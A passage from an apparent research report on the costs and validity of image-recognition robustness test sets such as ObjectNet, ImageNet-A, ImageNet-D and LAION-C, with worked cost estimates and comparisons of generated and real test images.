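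Barbu and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite about their own dataset. They agree that taking new photographs is hard, and point out that datasets made this way are much smaller than those gathered from the web. But they say automation and paid online workers make it possible on a large scale. Both views could be right, since a collection can be cheap per photograph and still take years to set up.

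### ObjectNet: cheap photographs, slow preparation

Barbu and colleagues estimate that each photograph took a worker about 1.5 minutes, and they paid an average of $10 an hour. Workers sent in 95,824 photographs, so simple arithmetic gives the total:

95,824 × 1.5 minutes ≈ 2,400 hours

2,400 hours × $10 per hour ≈ $24,000.

The cost per photograph depends on which photographs one counts.

| Photographs counted | Number | Workers' pay per photograph (arithmetic) |
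|---|---|---|
| All those submitted | 95,824 | $0.25 |
| Those kept in ObjectNet | 50,000 | $0.48 |
| Those in the 113 overlap classes | 18,574 | $1.29 |

The last row applies if you only want to test ImageNet-trained models, which can't name the other 200 classes. It understates how much of the set is usable, because zero-shot models such as CLIP can be tested on all of it.

The $24,000 estimate could be too high or too low. It includes payment for photographs that Barbu and colleagues later rejected. If they paid only for the 50,000 they kept, the total would be $12,500. But 1.5 minutes seems short for finding an object, carrying it to another room and balancing it at an odd angle. At three minutes per photograph, the total would be $48,000, which is still less than a dollar for each photograph kept.

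On top of the workers' pay, Amazon charges a fee for using Mechanical Turk. A 20% fee, for example, would add about $4,800. Someone also had to look at every photograph. At a guess of ten seconds each, this would have taken about 270 hours and cost $2,700 at the workers' wage.

The researchers' own time was probably worth far more. They spent three years working out the idea for ObjectNet and designing the app, and another year gathering the photographs, according to the MIT News article *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*. Mayo, one of the researchers, called it "incredibly tricky" to collect data in a way that controls for several biases. The team had to run trials to check whether workers understood the instructions. Even so, some workers tried to be helpful by labeling their objects or posing them on white backgrounds.

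Suppose one researcher cost $50,000 a year and spent half of those first three years on the design (both numbers are invented). That researcher's time alone would cost $75,000, about three times what the photographers earned, and ObjectNet has eight authors.

The collection lasted a year, probably because the project had to find workers who had the right objects, check their photographs and replace those that failed. The photography itself took 2,400 hours, a little more than one person's full-time work for a year, but nearly 6,000 people shared it, at about 24 minutes each. On average, the project received about 260 photographs a day, which took workers fewer than seven hours in total.

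Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that ObjectNet was time-consuming. "Resource-intensive" fits the researchers' labour much better than the money they paid for photographs.

### ImageNet-A: months of looking at pictures

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from existing photographs, so they paid nobody to take them. They report that graduate students built ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O by hand "over several months".

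Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs and ran ten crops of each through two ResNet-50s, for a total of about 1.63 million classifications. At an assumed 100 crops per second, which is slow for a graphics card, one machine would finish in about four and a half hours. If all 200 classes had started with as many photographs, the same machine would have needed 38 days, or under 8 days at 500 crops per second. The work could be split across several machines and run unattended.

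The automatic steps left 1,452 photographs, and the students had time to choose only 80 of them. Human selection therefore limited the size of ImageNet-A, since adding more photographs of this class would have taken more hours of looking but no more computing.

Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of candidate images. If they viewed 50,000 at half a minute each, this would have taken about 420 hours, or ten weeks full-time, which is consistent with several months of work alongside other duties.

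The two sets that the students built contain 9,500 images. At ObjectNet's $0.48 per image, they would have cost about $4,600, which pays for 460 hours of work at a crowd worker's wage of $10 an hour. If the students together spent more than that on the selection, or about eleven full-time weeks, each of their images cost more in labour than an ObjectNet photograph. That seems quite likely for several people working over several months. ObjectNet's total would still be higher once its years of design are included.

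Hendrycks and colleagues wanted pictures with only one of their classes, but a large share of photographs contain several. Someone therefore had to compare each picture with the whole class list, which the students knew by heart. Ordinary crowd labelling would have been cheaper per hour, but a worker asked only "Is there a dragonfly?" can answer correctly and still miss a second object from the list.

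One could instead ask workers a separate question for each class. With 1,452 dragonfly candidates and 200 classes, that would take 290,400 questions. At two seconds per question and $10 an hour, getting one answer to each would cost about $1,600 for the dragonfly class alone. Grouping similar classes would reduce the number of questions, but workers would then need to know which objects belong to each group. Learning 200 classes makes sense for a student who will use them for months, but not for someone who works for 24 minutes, the average for ObjectNet's photographers.

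Filtering also makes checking harder because it raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 1% of the downloaded dragonfly photographs, about 814, show something else. A good network will rarely call them dragonflies, so nearly all of them would pass the filter as apparent mistakes by the network. They would then make up about 9% of the 8,925 remaining photographs, and a careless human check would leave many of them in the finished set.

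### Stylized-ImageNet: about ten hours of computing

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by running each ImageNet photograph, together with a painting, through the style-transfer network once, so they had no collection phase. Huang and Belongie's published speeds, given earlier, allow an estimate of how long the roughly 1.33 million photographs took.

| Method | Time per picture | Time for all pictures on one machine (arithmetic) |
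|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 0.027 seconds | 10 hours |
| Older iterative method | 14 seconds | 216 days |

These figures are rough because Huang and Belongie timed slightly larger pictures, and the estimate leaves out the time for reading and saving files. Newer hardware would be faster. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, running AdaIN on the entire set would cost about $30, or roughly two thousandths of a cent per picture.

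Geirhos and colleagues write that the iterative method would have taken "prohibitively long", which fits the 216 days it would have needed on one machine. Twenty machines could have done the work in 11 days, for about $15,500 at the same assumed price. The iterative method was practical for the 1,280 cue-conflict images, which need only about five hours at 14 seconds each.

Training a network on Stylized-ImageNet takes much more computing than making the set. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 60 passes over the stylized pictures, so the network processed about 77 million pictures, compared with the 1.33 million repainted to make the set.

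Stylized-ImageNet was cheap to make because ImageNet's makers had already collected and labelled the photographs, and Huang and Belongie had developed the style-transfer method. A group that wanted stylized pictures of objects outside ImageNet would first have to find and label photographs of them.

The comparison with people was the slow part of the project. Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds, plus 0.3 seconds of feedback in practice trials. The table assumes that all 97 participants completed the 320-trial practice session.

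| | Trials | Seconds per trial | Hours (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trials | 48,560 | 2.2 | 29.7 |
| Practice | 31,040 | 2.5 | 21.6 |
| Total | 79,600 | | 51.2 |

Practice takes up a large share of the time because many of the experiments were short. People who judged the 48 texture pictures practiced for more than 13 minutes, then finished the experiment in under two. Participants in the cue-conflict experiments earned €10 an hour or course credit, and those in the others could earn a bonus of up to €5. If everyone had been paid €10 an hour and had received the full bonus available to them, the total would have been about €850.

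The 51 hours exclude breaks, instructions and the experimenter's time. Participants sat in a dark cabin with a chin rest and a fast monitor, so Geirhos and colleagues couldn't test hundreds of people over the internet. With one cabin, the testing would fill six or seven working days, and scheduling appointments for 97 people would make it take longer.

Even this small expense wasn't really part of the cost of making Stylized-ImageNet, because the participants saw cue-conflict images and other altered pictures. Geirhos and colleagues saved time and money by not having anyone check the stylized pictures.

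### What other commissioned photographs cost

ObjectNet's $0.48 covers only the workers' pay. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller price for comparison. The project commissioned 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions through Appen, a company that recruits and pays workers for such tasks. More than 4,500 people took the photographs, and Appen's staff checked every image.

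Ramaswamy and colleagues give the cost as $1.08 per image, including pay for workers and checkers but not the researchers' time. At that rate, the dataset's 61,940 images would cost about $67,000, but their datasheet gives a total of $54,000, or $0.87 per image. Since $54,000 would pay for exactly 50,000 images at $1.08 each, one of the figures may refer to a smaller, planned number of photographs, though this is a guess.

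Either price is higher than ObjectNet's, which makes sense because it includes recruitment and checking. The photographs were easier to take than ObjectNet's. GeoDE asked workers for a well-lit, unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the picture, but didn't prescribe a room, rotation or viewpoint. Workers could also send up to three photographs of different objects of the same type in one task. The project collected its images during 2022 and released them in January 2023, so it was much faster than ObjectNet.

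Ramaswamy and colleagues call cost the chief drawback of their method. *DataS^3* (2025), which studies how to choose useful training images, warns that collecting images through paid workers can be "prohibitively expensive". It contrasts this with gathering images from the web, which is cheap and easy to extend. The warning is fair for a training set of a million images, which would cost a million dollars at a dollar each. A test set can be far smaller, and many research grants could cover $54,000 to $67,000.

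The money also paid for copyright ownership, the photographers' permission to use the images for machine learning, and even coverage of regions, all of which web photographs often lack. The even coverage made it possible to see that a CLIP model recognised 85.8% of the objects in photographs from Europe but only 78.7% of those from Africa.

When each photograph costs about a dollar, it matters which ones a project buys. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced some ImageNet photographs in a training set with GeoDE photographs from one region at a time. Those from Africa and East Asia brought the largest improvement for the most classes, and the gains hadn't levelled off when the available photographs ran out. The experiment was about training, but the makers of a test set could save money in a similar way by first collecting a small sample and then buying more of the kinds of photographs that models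 get wrong.

A more labour-intensive method is to send photographers to people's homes. In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues prepared 38,479 such images, from 404 homes in 63 countries, for machine learning. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, organised the visits. Photographers spent up to a day in each home, often with a local helper who gathered information about the family's income and way of life. Collection had been going on since 2014, according to *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022).

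If every visit took a whole day, a Dollar Street photographer produced about 95 of the published pictures per day. At ObjectNet's 1.5 minutes per photograph, a worker could take 320 in eight hours. Some of Dollar Street's photographers were volunteers, and others received the usual rate for their country. If the average payment were $200 per visit, an invented figure, the photography would cost about $81,000, or $2.10 per image, not counting travel and the local helpers.

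Photographing people's homes in person can include families that a phone app would miss. Dollar Street includes families without internet access and with monthly incomes as low as $26.99, whereas everyone who contributed to GeoDE needed a smartphone. A dataset with a low price per image may therefore leave out the people who are hardest to reach.

| Set | Images | Main labour or computing | Cost per image |
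|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 2,400 hours of photography (arithmetic) | $0.48 in workers' pay (arithmetic) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | Several months of selection by students, shared with ImageNet-O | Depends on the students' hours |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 1.33 million | 10 hours of computing (arithmetic) | Far below one cent (arithmetic) |
| GeoDE | 61,940 | Photographs by over 4,500 workers, plus checking | $0.87 (arithmetic) or $1.08 |
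| Dollar Street | 38,479 | 404 home visits of up to a day | About $2.10 (arithmetic, with an invented daily rate) |

### What makes collection expensive

A simple formula separates the costs that grow with each photograph from those a project pays only once:

cost per kept photograph = (p + c) / (1 − r) + F / n.

Here p is the pay for each submitted photograph, c is the cost of checking it, and r is the share of submitted photographs that checkers reject. F is the fixed cost of designing the project, and n is the number of photographs kept.

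For ObjectNet, p is $0.25 and r is 48%. With the earlier guesses for checking ($0.028 per photograph) and design ($75,000), the cost is about $0.53 + $1.50 = $2.03 per photograph, about three quarters of which is design. The exact share depends on those guesses, but design would remain the largest item unless it had cost less than about $27,000.

Rejected photographs nearly doubled what Barbu and colleagues paid workers for each usable one. Halving the share rejected, from 48% to 24%, would have lowered that figure from $0.48 to $0.33. The app's confirmation questions couldn't stop someone who had knowingly photographed a screen, but an automatic check for screens during upload might have saved some of the money.

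Images of rare objects take longer to collect and are rejected more often. ObjectNet's app offered each worker ten objects at once. If a worker had an independent 5% chance of owning each object, the chance of owning none would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so most workers would have to ask for another list. If the chance were 50%, only about one list in a thousand would contain nothing the worker owned. Barbu and colleagues found that rare classes were more likely to have wrong images before checking. They had already dropped 52 classes as too rare, which kept the cost down but made the test less varied.

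Checking each photograph costs little, but it is hard to avoid. Some faults, such as photographs of screens, were common in ObjectNet. Privacy problems were rarer, but checkers still had to find them. About 0.23% of the pictures sent in for ObjectNet showed a face or other private information, so a checker has to look at more than 400 to find one. In GeoDE, 0.78% of the images contained identifiable information. Generated images need checking too. Zhang and colleagues had graduate students check ImageNet-D, then paid 679 workers to complete 1,540 labelling tasks, for a set of only 4,835 images.

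Privacy requirements can also waste work or add to it after the photographs are finished. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues left finished Dollar Street images out of their machine-learning dataset if the consent forms predated newer rules such as the European Union's data protection law. Families can also withdraw their pictures at any time, so someone has to maintain the dataset for as long as it is in use.

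Writing clear instructions takes longest when a project wants unusual pictures. Contributors misunderstood even GeoDE's simple request, sending too few pictures of stoves until Ramaswamy and colleagues explained that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface counted. ObjectNet's rotations were much harder to explain, and the animations and camera overlay were part of the three years of design.

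### Paying again when models catch up

A difficult test set loses much of its value once most models do well on it, and its makers must then decide whether to build another. A replacement would cost far more for some of these three sets than for others.

Restyling ImageNet with new paintings would take about another ten hours. The new pictures would be difficult in the same way, and developers can just as easily make similar ones for training.

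Repeating ImageNet-A's filtering with a stronger model would require more human work for each usable photograph. Suppose the new model failed on only 1% of the correctly labelled dragonflies, about 800 photographs. If another 800 had wrong labels, as in the earlier example, about half of the photographs that passed the filter would be useless. Downloading more photographs could provide enough difficult ones, but it would also bring in more wrong labels.

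A second ObjectNet should be much cheaper than the first because the app already exists. With the same pay, rejection rate and guess at the cost of checking, another 50,000 photographs would cost about $27,000. Collecting them would probably still take many months, and any new controls would need more design and testing.

Barbu and colleagues planned harder versions of ObjectNet, with more clutter, more partly hidden objects and different lighting. Some of the same researchers published an extension, *Growing ObjectNet*, in 2022, but no complete second collection seems to have replaced the original. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues still tested models on ObjectNet and built their own set from the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. The ObjectNet team may also have seen little reason to build a larger version. They told MIT News in 2019 that bigger versions with more angles wouldn't necessarily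 produce better results, and that they hoped the existing set would lead to new methods.

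## Generated and distorted images as cheaper tests

Researchers can have a program make the test images instead of collecting more photographs. ImageNet-D (2024) consists of pictures that an image generator made from short descriptions, and LAION-C (2025) consists of ImageNet photographs that a program distorted. Both still needed people to check pictures.

### How ImageNet-D works

Zhang and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. They combined each of the 113 classes shared by ObjectNet and ImageNet with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, one at a time. For example, a prompt might describe a backpack in a wheat field, a knitted backpack or a leather backpack. This gives 113 × 547 = 61,811 combinations, and each picture's label is the object named in its prompt.

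CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 94% to 96% of these pictures correctly, compared with 75% on ImageNet and 67% on ObjectNet, so an odd background, texture or material rarely misled it.

Zhang and colleagues made the test hard with the same kind of filter as ImageNet-A. They kept only pictures that three versions of CLIP and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 all got wrong. Using more models in the filter made the set harder for other models too, though adding models beyond four had less effect. Of the final 4,835 pictures, 3,764 test odd backgrounds, 498 test textures and 573 test materials.

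Such a filter also keeps pictures in which the generator failed to draw the requested object. After the graduate students' check, ten paid workers judged each picture, saying whether they could recognise the requested object and whether the object shown could be used as one. Zhang and colleagues used hidden test questions, such as a ladle labelled "chair", to identify careless workers and discarded their answers.

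They report 91.09% agreement on sampled pictures. The 1,540 tasks contained at most 20 pictures each, so with ten workers per picture, the tasks could cover only about 3,080 pictures. The workers therefore probably didn't see the whole set. If the other 9% reflects wrong or unclear labels, those labels could explain a good part of the best models' errors.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
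|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 32.3% | 12.6% |
| ViT-L/16, a vision transformer | 68.7% | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA, a vision-language model | 79.3% | 76.0% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model | 88.8% | 77.6% | 72.0% |

The vision-language models had an easier task because they chose between only two answers, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked highest. Random guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA did no better than chance on ImageNet-D, and MiniGPT-4's 72% isn't comparable with CLIP's 22%.

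Zhang and colleagues also applied their filter to ImageNet photographs. On those that remained, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.1%, LLaVA 41.4% and MiniGPT-4 65.2%, all lower than on ImageNet-D. They take this as evidence that failures on generated pictures carry over to new models about as well as failures on photographs do. The results also suggest that the filter, more than the generator, makes ImageNet-D hard. The comparison is imperfect, because the remaining photographs probably include many with wrong labels or several objects.

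### How LAION-C works

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed *LAION-C* to replace ImageNet-C, whose noise, blur and fog already occur in web training data. They searched LAION's web images and easily found pictures with similar damage. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it trained on similar images, a doubt that also applies to CLIP's scores on found photographs.

They designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

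- Mosaic replaces each square of a grid with another picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the photograph sideways and moves its colour channels out of line.
- Vertical lines redraws the photograph in short, slightly bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures.
- Stickers scatters 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs over it.
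- Luminance checkerboard makes the squares of a grid alternately lighter and darker.

Li and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and tool. They drew 500 validation photographs at random for each and removed by hand any that fitted more than one class. They kept 273 per class and applied six distortions to each photograph at five strengths, which gave 16 × 273 × 6 × 5 = 131,040 images. Checking the 8,000 candidates would take about 22 hours, at a guess of ten seconds each.

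The Fréchet Inception Distance from LAION's images, computed with CLIP features, was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C therefore seems less like web images than ImageNet-C does, but the distance alone can't rule out that some model has trained on similar images.

Li and colleagues evaluated 58 models. For nine that had trained on LAION images, they report a standard deviation in accuracy of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common test sets. A wide spread makes it easier to tell good models from bad ones. But the average LAION-C scores the paper lists for four LAION-trained models run from 36.4% to 57.3%, with a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The 27 points probably include differences in accuracy between weak and strong distortions, which would be large even for a single model.

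### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students each classified 600 distorted photographs in a laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each photograph for 2.5 seconds and had another 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Including a ten-minute warm-up for each student, this adds up to about 17 hours, or roughly €210 at the base pay of €12 an hour, excluding breaks and bonuses.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
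|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

(The figures are averages over the five strengths. Guessing would get 6.25%.)

The best models roughly match the best people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and do far better on the other distortions. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, averages 67.5% across the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for people and 19.9% for a ResNet-50. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, got 54.1% and 50.2%. Each student seems to have seen only two of the distortions, so the best person on each distortion is the best of about six students.

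Some of the models' advantage may come from shortcuts. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify it from the background visible between the stickers.

The models also make different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measure this with error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If each gets 70% of the images right, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.17 / 0.42, or about 0.4. That is near the top of the range Li and colleagues found between models and people, so even the models whose errors are most like people's score far below the maximum of 1.

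The results for shapes and stickers need some caution because the paper gives conflicting scores for one large vision transformer. One table lists 64.4% on geometric shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but averaging the scores for each strength in another table gives about 12% and 45%. The two tables agree on mosaics and vertical lines.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned this transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify most objects. But other developers could train on the same distortions, so Li and colleagues ask people not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

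### What an image generator adds to the picture

Generated images can differ from photographs in ways the prompt didn't request. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of plates in the grass, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of them. Unrequested differences, and not only the grass, may explain the low score.

The real cause was that the plates were empty. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but almost all the plates Stable Diffusion drew were empty. Vendrow and colleagues then used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for each class from ImageNet's photographs, so that the generator draws objects more like those in ImageNet. With the new word for "plate", accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it. When they asked for empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. Their photographs of real plates, with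 and without food, on a table and in the grass, confirmed that emptiness was the problem.

This matters for ImageNet-D because Zhang and colleagues used ordinary class names in their texts and included plates among their classes. When a model misclassifies a plate in an odd place, the error may have little to do with the place. Commissioned photographs can have the same problem. Plates were among ObjectNet's hardest classes for a ResNet-152, and people who photograph a plate in a bedroom probably don't put food on it.

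The generator can also draw the wrong object, and automatic filters only partly solve this. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on generated pictures that people had labelled. A filter based on CLIP caught 90% of the pictures that no longer showed the right class, but also rejected 36% of the good ones. Many of the good pictures it rejected were hard, so the filter made the test too easy. A filter combining CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, caught 88% of the bad pictures and rejected only 12% of the good ones. When people later checked, about 1% of the remaining pictures showed the wrong class.

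Generated pictures may also be too clean. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that models trained on generated images perform much worse on images with noise, blur and simulated snow than models trained on photographs, and attributes this to the generated images lacking such flaws. A test made from similar images would miss errors that those flaws cause.

### Whether the scores carry over to photographs

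Several comparisons address whether generated or distorted images can replace real photographs in tests, but none is conclusive. Dünkel and colleagues made the most direct comparison for generated images. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object, then tested it on generated images of snow, rain and fog and on OOD-CV's real photographs of the same weather. Accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95% in mild weather and fell as the weather got worse, but it remained higher than on the real photographs.

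The researchers think the real photographs were harder partly because they also differed in size, quality and noise. That may well be true, but bad weather and bad picture quality often occur together, so the generated test would have given too optimistic an estimate of how well a model would do in real snow.

The best evidence on distorted images comes from a different task, labelling every part of a street scene. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on images distorted by software with their scores on photographs taken in bad conditions.

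| Computed damage | Real photographs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that computed damage is a reliable substitute overall, though not for every condition. "Reliable" seems a little strong, because a correlation of 0.759 accounts for about 58% of the variation between models, and computed fog predicts performance in real fog less well than computed frost does. The correlations also measure relative performance, so a model could rank first on both tests and still fail often in real fog. LAION-C's distortions don't imitate any real condition, so these results have little bearing on it.

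In their ImageNet-D paper, Zhang and colleagues report scores for the same models on ImageNet, ObjectNet and ImageNet-D. The table below, calculated from these scores, shows how well ImageNet and ImageNet-D each predict the models' ranking on ObjectNet. The calculation isn't in the paper, and it leaves out the vision-language models because they had only two answers to choose from.

| Score used to predict the ObjectNet ranking | 17 ImageNet-trained models | The same 17 plus three CLIP models |
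|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-D accuracy | 0.70 | 0.81 |

(These are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.)

Among ImageNet-trained models, ImageNet accuracy predicts the ranking on ObjectNet almost perfectly, and accuracy on ImageNet-D predicts it clearly less well. ImageNet-D's filter may partly explain this. Wide ResNet-50, which is closely related to the ResNet-50 used for filtering, ranks fifth of the 17 models on ObjectNet but 13th on ImageNet-D.

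ImageNet-D is a better guide to ObjectNet accuracy once the CLIP models are included. CLIP's ResNet-101 is less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-101 on ImageNet but more accurate on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-D. Its advantage on ObjectNet's real photographs therefore appears in ImageNet-D scores but not in ImageNet scores, even though three of the four models used to filter ImageNet-D's images were CLIP models. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the comparison includes only three CLIP models.

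A training experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that progress on generated pictures may overstate progress on photographs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with about 111,000 extra images, either ImageNet photographs or generated pictures that the filtering models had classified correctly. The generated pictures raised its ImageNet-D accuracy from 8.6% to 27.9%, but its ObjectNet accuracy only from 21.5% to 26.1%. Extra ImageNet photographs raised ObjectNet accuracy to 24.8%.

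### Price, control and renewal

Dünkel and colleagues' benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, such as heavy snow or a cartoon style, at five strengths. They report spending about 2,000 hours on graphics cards to prepare the generator and about 350 to make the pictures. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for renting such a card, that comes to roughly $7,050, or 3.7 cents for each of the 192,168 pictures they kept, compared with the 48 cents per usable picture that ObjectNet's photographers earned.

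Many generated pictures were rejected too. Fifty starting points for each class and change, with six versions of each picture including the unchanged one, would give 420,000 pictures. By that count, 46% were kept, a slightly smaller share than for ObjectNet. But a rejected picture costs a fraction of a cent to make, so a high rejection rate matters much less here.

The main advantage over photographs is control. For each class and change, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's internal numbers:

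θ* = θ + s · θ_change.

Here θ is the original generator and s sets the strength, so raising s adds more snow to nearly the same picture, which would be hard to do with photographs. Tests using this method showed that the ranking of models can depend on the strength. An ordinary vision transformer did better than its competitors on pictures with a mild painting style but worse when the style was strong. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that the control is incomplete because the generator may change other things along with the snow.

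These tests are also cheap to update. When models start doing well on them, a group can write new distortions or try a better image generator, although people would again need to check the images in a new version of ImageNet-D.

Neither ImageNet-D nor LAION-C can show how often a model fails in ordinary use. For ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues paired every object with every background, so they requested a bench in a swimming pool as often as a bench in a park, and they kept only the images that models misclassified. LAION-C has the same number of images for each distortion, and most users will never encounter any of these distortions. Estimating a failure rate would still require a representative sample of real photographs from the place where the model will be used.

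### Benchmarks from 2026

Recent benchmarks mix these approaches. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench*, a test of 40,000 pairs of objects and categories for vision-language models, using a mostly automatic procedure with minimal human checking. They report that current models still lose a notable amount of accuracy on it, even for common categories. *What Remains OOD?* (October 2026) combines generated pictures with images from web searches and marks the generated ones.

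Researchers also still use older distorted images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares 31 models with people on 14 sets of distorted pictures from an existing benchmark, which saved the cost of new human trials. Mahbub and Biswas also tested their ranking method on ImageNet-C and on 1,600 photographs from Dollar Street.
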